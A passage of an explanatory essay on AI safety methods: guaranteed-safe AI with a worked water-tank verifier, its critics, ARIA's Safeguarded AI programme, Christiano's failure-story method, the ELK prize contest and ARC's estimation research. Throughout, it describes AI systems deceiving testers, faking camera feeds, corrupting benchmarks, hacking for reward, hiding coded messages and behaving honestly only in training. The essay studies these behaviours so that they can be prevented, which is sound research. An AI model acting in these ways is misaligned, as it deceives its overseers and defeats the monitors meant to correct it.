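Their case starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI tested the model behind ChatGPT for months, but users got round its precautions within a day of release. A test result also holds only while conditions stay the same. A driverless car may cover a million miles safely, but human drivers may then get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. A deceptive AI might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. They credit engineering theory for the difference, though better materials presumably helped too.

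This approach has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* states, in that model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model and produces a certificate, such as a formal proof that a short program can check.

Suppose a water company lets an AI run the pumps on a tank. Let x be the water level in centimetres above or below its target. Each minute the AI chooses how much water to pump in or out, which changes the level by u, and customers and rain change it by a further amount w that nobody controls. The world model consists of the equation x′ = x + u + w, where x′ is the level a minute later, and the claim that w is never more than 4 cm in either direction. The specification is that the level stays within 10 cm of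 the target.

The verifier allows an action only if |x + u| ≤ 6. If the AI proposes anything else, a simple backup pumps the water straight back to the target, which always passes the check. The proof takes one line:

|x′| = |x + u + w| ≤ |x + u| + |w| ≤ 6 + 4 = 10.

If the level starts within the limit, it is still within the limit a minute later, and the same argument applies to every minute after that. The theorem holds even if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands, or one that is trying to flood the building, because the verifier checks only what the AI proposes.

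The certificate proves that the level stays within 10 cm if the world behaves as the model describes. The proof assumes that the equation is right, that w never exceeds 4 cm, that the sensor reads correctly, that the pump responds correctly to commands, and that the verifier's own code works. Engineers can allow for some of these assumptions being wrong. For example, they can allow for sensor error by tightening the check from 6 cm to 5 cm, but only if they know the error is at most 1 cm. The certificate also doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as the cost of electricity.

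Suppose a water main bursts and the level drops by 7 cm in a minute. If the AI's last action would have brought the level to the target, the level falls to −7 and no harm follows. If the action would have brought it to −5, which the verifier allows, the level falls to −12 and breaks the limit. The proof is valid in both cases, but one of its premises was false during that minute, so its guarantee doesn't cover it.

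The company could have planned for the burst main by raising the bound on w from 4 cm to 9 cm. The verifier would then have to require |x + u| ≤ 1, which would leave the AI almost no choice of action. With a bound above 10 cm, no action would pass, not even the backup's. A more cautious world model makes the guarantee more believable but leaves the AI less room to be useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that accounts for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the chance of a disturbance above 4 cm is one in a million each minute, whatever has happened before. The tank then has at least a 99.86% chance of staying safe for a day, but the lower bound for a year (525,600 minutes) is only 59%. To promise 99.9% for a year, the company would need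 such disturbances to occur no more than about once in a thousand years. It can't establish that rate by proof, and few water companies have the records to support it.

The same paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | In the tank example | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The equation, with w at most 4 cm | No model; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
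| Safety specification | Level within 10 cm of target | None | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | The check on x + u | No quantitative guarantee | A sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The formal definition of a guaranteed safe system also allows an asymptotic guarantee, like the one for logical inductors, which holds in the limit but may not guarantee anything about a given day. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers that give only asymptotic guarantees below the levels they think strong guarantees need. The definition's most demanding condition is that the world model should cover every future effect of the AI and its environment that is relevant to the specification.

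### Has the problem only moved?

In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, objected that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to convince him that the model matches reality, and he would rather they spent that time listing what could go wrong and explaining why it would or wouldn't.

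Defenders of the framework accept that a guarantee is only as good as its model, but they answer that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down. This answer is good for the tank, because an engineer can compare "w never exceeds 4 cm" with ten years of records, and a regulator can ask about burst mains. It is less convincing for a model with a million learned parts, where the assumptions may be written down but too complicated for anyone to check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and one of their higher levels requires human experts to audit the entire model.

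Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the numerical weights of even a small language model are far beyond the reach of verification tools. Defenders largely agree and don't try to verify them. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that the world is often easier to model than the AI acting in it. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But the rulebook is a complete model of chess, whereas a model of a water tank may leave out the possibility of a burst main.

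Andrew Dickson, another critic, uses the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing to show how much a correct proof can leave out. NASA's engineers verified that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of certain faults in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof of the code would have left most of the risk in place.

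### Biology and human behaviour

Dickson's main objection is that nobody has a complete set of rules for the things people most fear from AI. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another of the framework's authors, had proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus will affect a person would require simulating the physics of a whole body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

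Dickson adds that even with the right rules, a simulation needs accurate starting data. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

The main reply is *over-approximation*, which means using a model loose enough to include everything that could happen. The bound on w is an example, because the company doesn't need to predict when customers will run a bath. Defenders say a verifier doesn't need to simulate a body to show that a virus cannot infect people. It could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious test.

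The reply answers an easier question than Dickson's, because it is easier to show that something cannot enter a human cell than that it cannot harm people. A crop disease that cannot enter a human cell could still cause a famine. Researchers also can't yet run the easier check reliably, as its proponents admit. Still, Dickson's demand for a complete simulation is too strong. A proof needs only a sound bound on whatever the specification mentions, and for some specifications that takes far less than simulating a whole body.

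For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things people might do and requiring the verifier to check safety for every one. This is close to the infra-Bayesian approach, and defenders of the framework mention infra-Bayesian probabilities as one way to express it. The method works well when people matter only through something simple, such as how much water they use, but badly when the AI talks to them. If the model allows any response to a sentence, some response will be disastrous, and the verifier can't approve the sentence. If the model rules out the disastrous responses, its author has assumed that the AI cannot persuade anyone to respond that way, which is a large part of what the proof was supposed to establish.

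Omohundro disputed the claim that the rules are missing. He argued that physicists already have the laws they need, since the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Even if he is right, we may not be able to calculate what those laws imply. One sceptic argued that somebody who knew only the fundamental equations, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict the kinds of ice that form under high pressure. Another participant defended Omohundro's physics but thought the sceptic was probably right about verification. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect deriving world models from physics to involve "immense computational complexity".

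Proponents also argue that good world models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, so if the world is predictable enough for the AI to be dangerous, it should be predictable enough to model. However, a dangerous AI needs to predict only one plan that works, while a verifier has to bound everything that might go wrong. And if the knowledge needed for the model is inside the AI that people are trying to contain, they can't simply trust the AI to report it accurately.

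### Monitors, backups and narrower uses

Because the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to compare its predictions with what happens. If the two disagree, a trustworthy backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. (Switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe.)

When the main bursts, the tank's monitor detects a 7 cm drop, more than the 4 cm the model allows, and hands control to the backup. By then the level may already be at −12. The backup aims for the target each minute, so if the pump is strong enough, the level stays at −7, inside the limit, even if the leak continues at 7 cm a minute. The backup can withstand disturbances of up to 10 cm because it reserves none of the margin for the AI's choices. This makes the system safer, but the level was still outside the limit for a minute. A brief violation may be acceptable for a water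 tank, but it would not be if the violation were the release of a virus.

One critic liked the monitoring but said it would be pointless if its advocates really believed they had a guarantee. That seems unfair, since aircraft designers also fit backups to systems they trust. But relying on a monitor does mean that the safety of the whole system depends on how quickly the monitor can detect an error and whether the damage can be undone, and the original certificate covers neither.

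Defenders also recommend the method only for fields with well-understood science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots. Critics complain that advocates talk about narrow, closed systems when asked whether the method is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. The complaint is partly right. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to outperform verified software at many tasks, so somebody will still have to deal with the risks from systems the method doesn't cover.

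Useful work is still possible under this restriction. Omohundro says his own aim is to secure infrastructure against attack by AI, and that although verifying programs in general is undecidable, engineers can design particular programs to be verifiable. Software is a good candidate because a program's code sets out exactly what it does, so there is less of the world to model. The specification still has to state what the program is meant to do, so the choice of property matters. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but to prove that its ordinary messages will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database, the programmer would need a model of every other machine on the internet.

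It is also hard to show that a proof applies to the system actually in use. Dickson points out that a customer using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is the system the proof describes. Defenders propose cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but the customer would then have to trust the hardware.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Critics have asked for a working demonstration. The most prominent attempt at one is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple originally directed. Its first plan was to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would let other AI systems act only with a quantitative guarantee, and to demonstrate it in safety-critical industries. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the nine teams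 funded to work on applications. One planned to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries across the British power grid, using a kind of AI that grid operators had not adopted because it lacked safety guarantees. The other planned to verify AI that manages business processes.

The programme has since changed direction. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had abandoned an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* then announced that it would cancel the second round of physical applications and concentrate on cybersecurity. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

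Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 thesis for the programme, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also says that events have disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers limited protection if people can use an equally capable model without one.

The change doesn't prove the critics right, because none of these reasons is a failure of the world models for grids or factories. The existing physical projects will run to their planned end, but ARIA cancelled the round that would have taken such projects further. Dickson's question about guarantees in the physical world remains open. The programme ends in late 2027.

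A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* moves to a field where the mathematics is better established. It invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". People have found bugs in verified software too, however. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they produce. The attackers are useful because they can look for methods that the threat model left out.

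### When proofs become cheap

When Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds made their objections, writing a formal proof still took a great deal of expert labour. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI estimates that an average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate them.

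Formal proofs about software are also taking less work to produce. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which an AI system verified parts of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. When the researchers gave the system older versions with known flaws, it found the flaws and could not complete the proof. The project didn't cover the whole app, it benefited from Signal's earlier verification work, and people reviewed the key stages.

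This is good evidence for one of the framework's predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues had expected AI to take over much of the proving, and Omohundro had cited forecasts that it would match people with PhDs at theorem proving by 2026. Dickson didn't dispute that AI would help with proofs, but he thought the model and the specification were harder, and he saw much less evidence of progress on them.

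Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from its mathematics release the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean can catch a sign error in a proof, but not a hypothesis that differs from the one the mathematician meant.

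For the tank, a prover with little compute could produce a certificate for any bound on w up to 10 cm in a fraction of a second, but it couldn't determine whether the right bound was 4 cm or 7 cm. If the company also let the AI write the world model, an easy way to get a certificate would be to assume that w is always zero. It would be even easier with a model that required w to be both above 5 cm and below 4 cm. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every controller would pass, and a proof checker would accept the result.

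Ammann recognises this in her thesis. As machines do more of the proving, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to audit those carefully. ARIA therefore spends part of its money on tools that show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions. AI could also help. If one version of the specification limits the true water level and another limits the sensor reading, an assistant could point out that a stuck sensor satisfies the second while the tank overflows. Defenders don't want to automate the modelling completely, because a faulty or scheming assistant could introduce an error that would carry into the proof.

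Making proofs easier to produce also increases the amount of auditing. A company that could once verify only one component may soon have thousands of verified components, each with its own list of assumptions. It will then be short of people who know the pumps, pipes and customers well enough to notice what a list leaves out.

### When to stop

The definition of guaranteed safe AI implies a stopping rule. A developer can stop once a verifier has certified that, relative to the world model, the system's chance of violating the specification is below a level society has agreed to accept. Outsiders must be able to challenge the assumptions. The certificate may cover only a fixed period, after which the developer must verify the system again or put it into a safe mode.

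This is stricter than the theory-first rule, which requires only that the remaining defect be a precise problem. Its hardest requirement to apply is that the world model include every relevant effect. The water company can add burst mains to its model, then frozen pipes, then a saboteur. The verifier will issue a valid certificate at each stage, but the certificate doesn't show whether the model still omits a relevant effect.

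## The worst-case view: keep going until no failure story can be told

The water company can add burst mains to its model only after somebody has thought of them. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes thinking of such failures the theorist's main job. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between proposing a method of training an AI and trying to tell a plausible story about how that method ends in disaster. If he can tell one, he changes the method or drops it.

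He uses *egregious misalignment* to mean the disaster in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. A *failure story* is a concrete, plausible account of how a proposed method leads to it.

Most ideas for preventing egregious misalignment depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wants a method that works however those facts turn out. It must also be competitive, meaning that developers who use it don't get a much weaker or more expensive AI than those who don't. The problem would be easy without that condition, because an AI that did nothing would count as a solution, since it would never deceive anyone.

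He admits that this is a much higher bar than working in practice, and that it may be impossible to meet. But it speeds up the research, because thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it usually behaves. Theorists can also use simple, extreme examples, since the method is supposed to work on those too.

### Three proposals and how they fail

Christiano's first example is human feedback. A developer trains one network to predict what a set of cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and another to predict how people would rate the resulting video. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the highest rating.

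In the failure story, the predicting network models the world better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence for the AI in ways the network predicts correctly but no rater can see. The AI can use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show the raters whatever they like best. If the best honest plan would earn a rating of 8 and a plan that fakes the video would earn 10, the search picks the second plan. Unlike Carey's example, this failure doesn't need a mistake in the code.

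Christiano then adds details to see whether the story still makes sense. Perhaps the AI writes configuration files with a security hole that nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. Perhaps its task was to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. In 2021 he thought something like this would probably happen eventually, but was far from certain. He still rejected human feedback, because he only requires a failure story to be consistent with what he knows. Such stories now seem less far-fetched. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face to get reward, and argues that there is no conceptually surprising difference between that model and one that would try to take over a government.

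His second example, iterated amplification, gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would have missed. In the failure story, an AI learns its model of the world by searching through a vast number of candidates. The winning model predicts what the cameras will show and what happens out of sight, such as which code a distant computer is running. The assistants can't repeat the search that produced it, even in pieces, so they have no independent way to find out what is happening off camera. If the developers refuse to use the model, their competitors overtake them. If they use it, the AI may choose a plan in which the distant computer ends up hacking the cameras, and the assistants can't warn anyone.

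The third example, imitative generalization, is an attempt to fix this. The developers search only through models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants. They look for one that seems plausible and lets people predict the video. Someone who understood such a model could presumably work out whether the cameras had been hacked.

Suppose, though, that the best model describes everything as atoms and reads the video data directly off the atoms of the computer that stores it. People could use it to predict every frame, but they couldn't tell which atoms made up a burglar. Adding that information would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions. If every extra bit halves a model's prior plausibility, a 1,000-bit account of how atoms form people would divide that plausibility by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the search will leave it out.

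This story turned out to be impossible because a computer can't simulate, atom by atom, a world that contains it, a limit that also applies to Kosoy's agents. Christiano repaired the story by making the AI's model less detailed. The AI has to describe much of the world using shortcuts, but these might still be at a lower level than human concepts, or simply alien to them. Translating them into human terms would again make the model less plausible without improving its predictions. He decided that the repaired story could probably happen and went back to looking for a better method.

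### What rules a story out

Christiano expects failure stories to sound stranger as they become more concrete, and he doesn't count strangeness against them. To reject a story, he needs a contradiction, either within the story, as with the atoms, or between the story and a fact about the world. If he relies on a fact, he has to list it among the method's assumptions. One example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence. Once he accepts it, he can reject stories that violate it.

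Under the guarantee view, modellers write down their assumptions at the start. Christiano adds his one at a time, each to prevent a particular disaster, so it is easy to see what might go wrong if one of them is false. But an assumption that everybody makes without noticing won't be listed until somebody tells a failure story that violates it.

Many people object that real networks don't simulate physics or deduce theorems from axioms, as the networks in these stories do. Christiano agrees, but he expects powerful networks to do things that resemble both, and he doubts that a method would work on complicated reasoning if it fails on simple reasoning. ARC acknowledges in *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research* that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. A method might work because of some regularity that real networks have and the imaginary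 ones lack, but Christiano would already have rejected it on paper.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how Christiano knows when a failure story is strong enough to justify abandoning an algorithm. Years earlier, people had pointed out that iterated amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if each helper knew only one. Shah thought the story about off-camera information was mostly a clearer and more general version of that objection, so he wondered what had changed. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows it isn't, which is a low bar. He thought he had probably always been able to tell a failure story about amplification. He had hoped to fix it without too many big changes, and he saw no clear line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it. He had also moved to applied work in 2016 and didn't conclude until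 early 2018 that the theory needed new ingredients.

His low bar therefore tells a researcher when a method has a problem, but not when to give up on fixing it.

Shah also pointed out that the same failure story can be told about every method. The developers overlook some circumstance, the AI learns a rule that works in all the others, and then the overlooked circumstance arises. Christiano starts from this story too, but asks which rule the network learned, why training would favour it, and why it would lead the AI to kill people. He can't specify a billion parameters one by one, so at some point he has to judge that the remaining details could be filled in somehow. Shah replied that he couldn't reproduce those judgements. This is a weakness, because two people can apply Christiano's test to the same proposal and disagree about whether it has failed, and no proof checker can settle the matter.

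Another commenter ranked five standards that researchers might hold themselves to.

| Standard | The researcher is satisfied when |
|---|---|
| Naive alignment | There is a story about how the method works |
| Typical-case alignment | After a hard search for failures, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case alignment | After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure |
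| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | There is also a written argument that the method won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The commenter expected many AI companies to settle for naive alignment and the better ones for the typical case, and thought MIRI advocated the security mindset. Christiano accepted the worst-case label but saw little difference between it and ordinary paranoia, since the most plausible remaining failure story can become steadily less plausible as the work goes on. He saw the security mindset as a later stage of the same work. After searching for a while without finding a story, researchers can ask why stories seem impossible and try to turn the answer into an argument. He expected experiments to replace much of the theory before anyone got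 that far.

### Where the search ends

Christiano would count two outcomes as success. One is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story. He thinks researchers should then implement it, as the last step in making it precise, and see how it behaves. The other is a general account of why every algorithm fails in the worst case. That would identify the hard cases and show which further facts about the world any working method has to rely on.

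One commenter sketched an account of the second kind. Many proposals use a helper AI to check or train other AIs. The helper has to be capable enough to be useful, but simple enough for people to confirm that it isn't misaligned. Perhaps no AI is both. The commenter suggested that, between the first mammal and humans, evolution never produced a creature that was. The analogy is loose because evolution wasn't selecting for one, but the argument applies to a whole class of methods.

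Another commenter compared Christiano's procedure with *counterexample-guided search*, which programmers use to write software automatically. Suppose a computer needs a number divisible by every whole number from 1 to 6. It tries 6, which isn't divisible by 4. It then tries 4, the smallest number that passes that test, but 4 isn't divisible by 3. Next it tries 12, which is divisible by both 4 and 3 but not by 5. Finally it tries 60, which passes every test. Each step is an easy problem, either finding a number that passes a short list of tests or finding a new test that the number fails. The computer can stop at 60 because it can check all six divisors. Nobody can check every possible future, so Christiano's search ends when people run out of failure stories, which is weaker evidence than a completed check.

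In 2021, Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no known failure story at 25–50%. Much of his optimism came from intuition. He had first called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange" failure, and when a critic objected that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything, he changed the wording but kept the intuition. He thought a failure so far from what anyone wanted ought to be avoidable. For example, it ought to be possible to stop a computer from recording its owner's keystrokes and sending them to a stranger when it opens a zip file, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. He also argued that theorists usually either solve a problem or learn why they can't, though he conceded that his problem was much less precisely stated than theirs.

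He did not expect a literal proof of safety. At best, he thought, researchers would have some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a failure story. Experiments would still have to measure whether the safe version of a system cost 1.01 times as much as the ordinary one or 101 times as much. Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whichever key properties could be proved. He would also want tests with hostile inputs and with training deliberately made as bad as the safety argument permits. He thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

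### Prizes for a new counterexample

A commenter objected to the story about atoms, asking whether people would notice that they couldn't use the model to answer questions about burglars and send the AI back to find a better one. People could demand answers, but it would be hard to know whether those answers were true. This became ARC's next problem, *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), where the goal is to train an AI to answer straightforward questions honestly when it already has the information.

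ARC's standard example is a diamond in a guarded room. A *predictor* forecasts what the security camera will show. A *reporter* reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train the reporter on cases where people know the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what somebody watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond in full view, both say it is gone. If the thief first covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, the translator says it is gone and the simulator says it is safe. Training can't separate them on this case, because the people marking the answers would also think the diamond was safe. Asking the AI whether it is honest doesn't help either.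 In an imaginary conversation in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a model that computes what people are likely to believe says it is completely honest.

Early in 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had already published. A proposal could win without solving the problem, as long as ARC had to invent a new counterexample to defeat it. The published counterexamples assumed, among other things, that translation could be far more complicated than simulating a person, and that no later action might ever reveal that somebody had tampered with the camera. Entrants could also win by showing that some of these assumptions were impossible or inconsistent with each other. ARC gave a retroactive $5,000 prize to Dalrymple, who later led the Safeguarded AI programme.

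ARC received 197 proposals. According to *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC then sorted about 90% of the entries into families and described a counterexample to each family, so one counterexample could rule out a dozen proposals.

A human simulator always gives the same answer for the same video, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary. But a reporter can use the predictor's state to pick at random among the possible worlds that fit the video, which would make its answers vary without making them more accurate.

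The most popular idea among the prizewinners was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. Entrants responded by restricting the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with each other. ARC replied that a reporter might still hide the code in its answers about things the video leaves open, such as what happens on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this counterexample to rest on a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it gave these proposals prizes.

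Other entrants wanted to recognise human simulators by their resemblance to programs that predict people. ARC's counterexample was a scrambled simulator. Many cryptographers think any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals only what it outputs for each input. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even a scrambled simulator can be simpler than a translator, so training may still favour it.

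Sam Marks proposed that reporters should change their answers only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, a thief might cover the camera faster in each of a series of thefts, until the cover goes up between two frames. A translator gives nearly the same answers about the last two thefts, while a simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal needs a way to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is to compare the predictor's internal states. But if the predictor stores facts as sentences, its states for two very different worlds might differ only by the word "not".

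Another family of proposals matches a view that ARC says is common among machine-learning researchers. These proposals start with a weak predictor and an honest reporter and improve both gradually, so that staying honest always takes a smaller change than becoming dishonest. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor adds a fundamentally new way of making predictions and gives it little weight at first. To stay honest, the reporter immediately needs a complete second translator for the new part. Adding a human simulator for that part is simpler, so the reporter may end up honest about some things and not others.

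These counterexamples show what a solution would have to withstand, but not how often real networks behave like human simulators. ARC wrote that such situations may or may not come up in practice. Some of the counterexamples were uncertain even in theory. ARC's counterexample to compressing the predictor's state, for instance, might require more computation than any reporter could do. ARC was surprised by how many entries repeated approaches it had already considered. This might mean that the easy ideas were running out, though the entrants were all responding to ARC's own account of the problem.

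### From stories to explanations

Entrants kept looking for a rule that would reward honest reporters without first working out why a reporter gave its answers. ARC next looked for explanations of what networks do. It described *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on an open problem central to its approach to ELK, as part of this effort. A later summary described ARC's research focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, with formal verification. Unlike Dalrymple and colleagues, ARC wants to know what happens inside the AI, but it will accept a good estimate instead of the proof they want.

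Mathematicians make such estimates with *heuristic arguments*, which treat quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in 13.8² ≈ 190 cases, or 0.5% of the time. But they are related, because if n is odd, so is n + 2. Allowing for this and for similar facts about divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes raises the estimate to about 0.7%, which is close to the actual frequency. The argument is not a proof, but it can be improved whenever somebody finds structure it missed.

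ARC relies on the *no-coincidence principle*, a name Christiano credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Informally, if something happens that is wildly improbable according to a heuristic argument, there is a reason for it. For example, a reversible circuit shuffles the possible strings of bits. If a random circuit on three bits is like a random shuffle of the eight possible strings, the chance that it leaves them all in place is 1 in 8!, or 1 in 40,320. On 100 bits the chance is negligible. Anyone who found a long, random-looking 100-bit circuit that left every string in place would look for a reason, such as the second half undoing the first.

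A network with randomly chosen weights would also be very unlikely to perform well. If the principle holds for networks, a network's good performance has an explanation, and someone who knew it could check whether it would still apply in new conditions. For example, the explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

### Competing with random samples

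Until 2025, ARC had no specific benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. *Competing with sampling* (2025) supplied one, the *matching sampling principle*. The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. ARC conjectures that there is always a method that uses the network's structure instead and is at least as accurate for the same computing time.

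The reason for taking the worst-case view is that some catastrophes are too rare to measure by sampling. Suppose a model does something terrible only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. But multiplying is valid only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. An estimator therefore needs an explanation of how the parts of the network are related.

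ARC calls an estimator *mechanistic* if it never relies on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the Liouville function, λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about a billion.

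Among the first eight numbers, λ is +1 for 1, 4 and 6, and −1 for 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, so the values add up to −2. Extrapolating from these eight gives an average of −2/8 = −0.25. A mechanistic estimator starts from a heuristic argument that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so its initial estimate is zero. Checking eight numbers replaces the estimate for those eight only, so the overall estimate becomes −2/2³⁰, or about −0.000000002. This is far closer to the true average, which is nearly zero. The eight numbers weren't a random sample, but a random sample of that size would often be just as misleading.

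The heuristic argument could have been wrong. Winer notes that mathematicians have proved the claim about half the values but not the claim that different values are unrelated. If λ had some hidden pattern, the mechanistic estimator would miss it, but a large sample might detect it. ARC conjectures that any such pattern has a short explanation, and that an estimator given this explanation would match the sample's accuracy.

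ARC's first attempt to state this formally had a loophole, because the explanation could consist of the right answer. The revised version gives the network a second input, the context c, and asks for the average output in a context chosen at random. The explanation can't be much longer than the description of the network, so it can't list the answers for every context. (A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values.) For any tolerance ε, the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and must satisfy

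E[(G(c) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² · E[V(c)],

where G(c) is the estimate, μ(c) is the true average output in context c, V(c) is the variance of the output there, and E averages over contexts. The right-hand side is the error one would expect from sampling. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has time for 10,000 runs, and its average squared error must be no more than a ten-thousandth of the variance.

The principle is still a worst-case claim, because it is supposed to hold for every architecture and every setting of a network's weights. But a counterexample would now be a particular kind of network with no adequate short explanation, and a mathematician could study that network without judging whether a story about the future is plausible.

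The scrambled programs from the ELK contest remain a problem. If somebody has scrambled a network, there may be no feasible way to find an explanation by examining the finished weights. ARC proposes building the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms. It hopes this would take about as much computation as the training itself, roughly doubling the total.

### What ARC can test and what it can't yet state

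ARC had already tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The best methods used importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for this. Methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity did worse but still beat ordinary sampling. The researchers then moved to simpler networks with random weights, as Jacob Hilton explains in his talk *Low probability estimation*.

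ARC has had more success there. For simple random networks, it has an algorithm that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out the means, variances and higher-order correlations layer by layer. By 2025 ARC had shown experimentally that the algorithm is competitive with sampling and had sketched a proof. It had also made partial progress on a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained, which it calls a fairly narrow setting. ARC and the company AIcrowd have since launched a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks.

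This is a much better test of progress than whether Christiano can think of a story. Shah couldn't reproduce Christiano's judgements about plausibility, but anybody can run two estimators on the same networks for the same time and compare their errors. Somebody still has to judge whether an estimator is "mechanistic", because ARC has no formal definition of the term. That judgement matters because an estimator that relied on samples in some hidden way might score well and still miss a model that misbehaves only in cases nobody has sampled.

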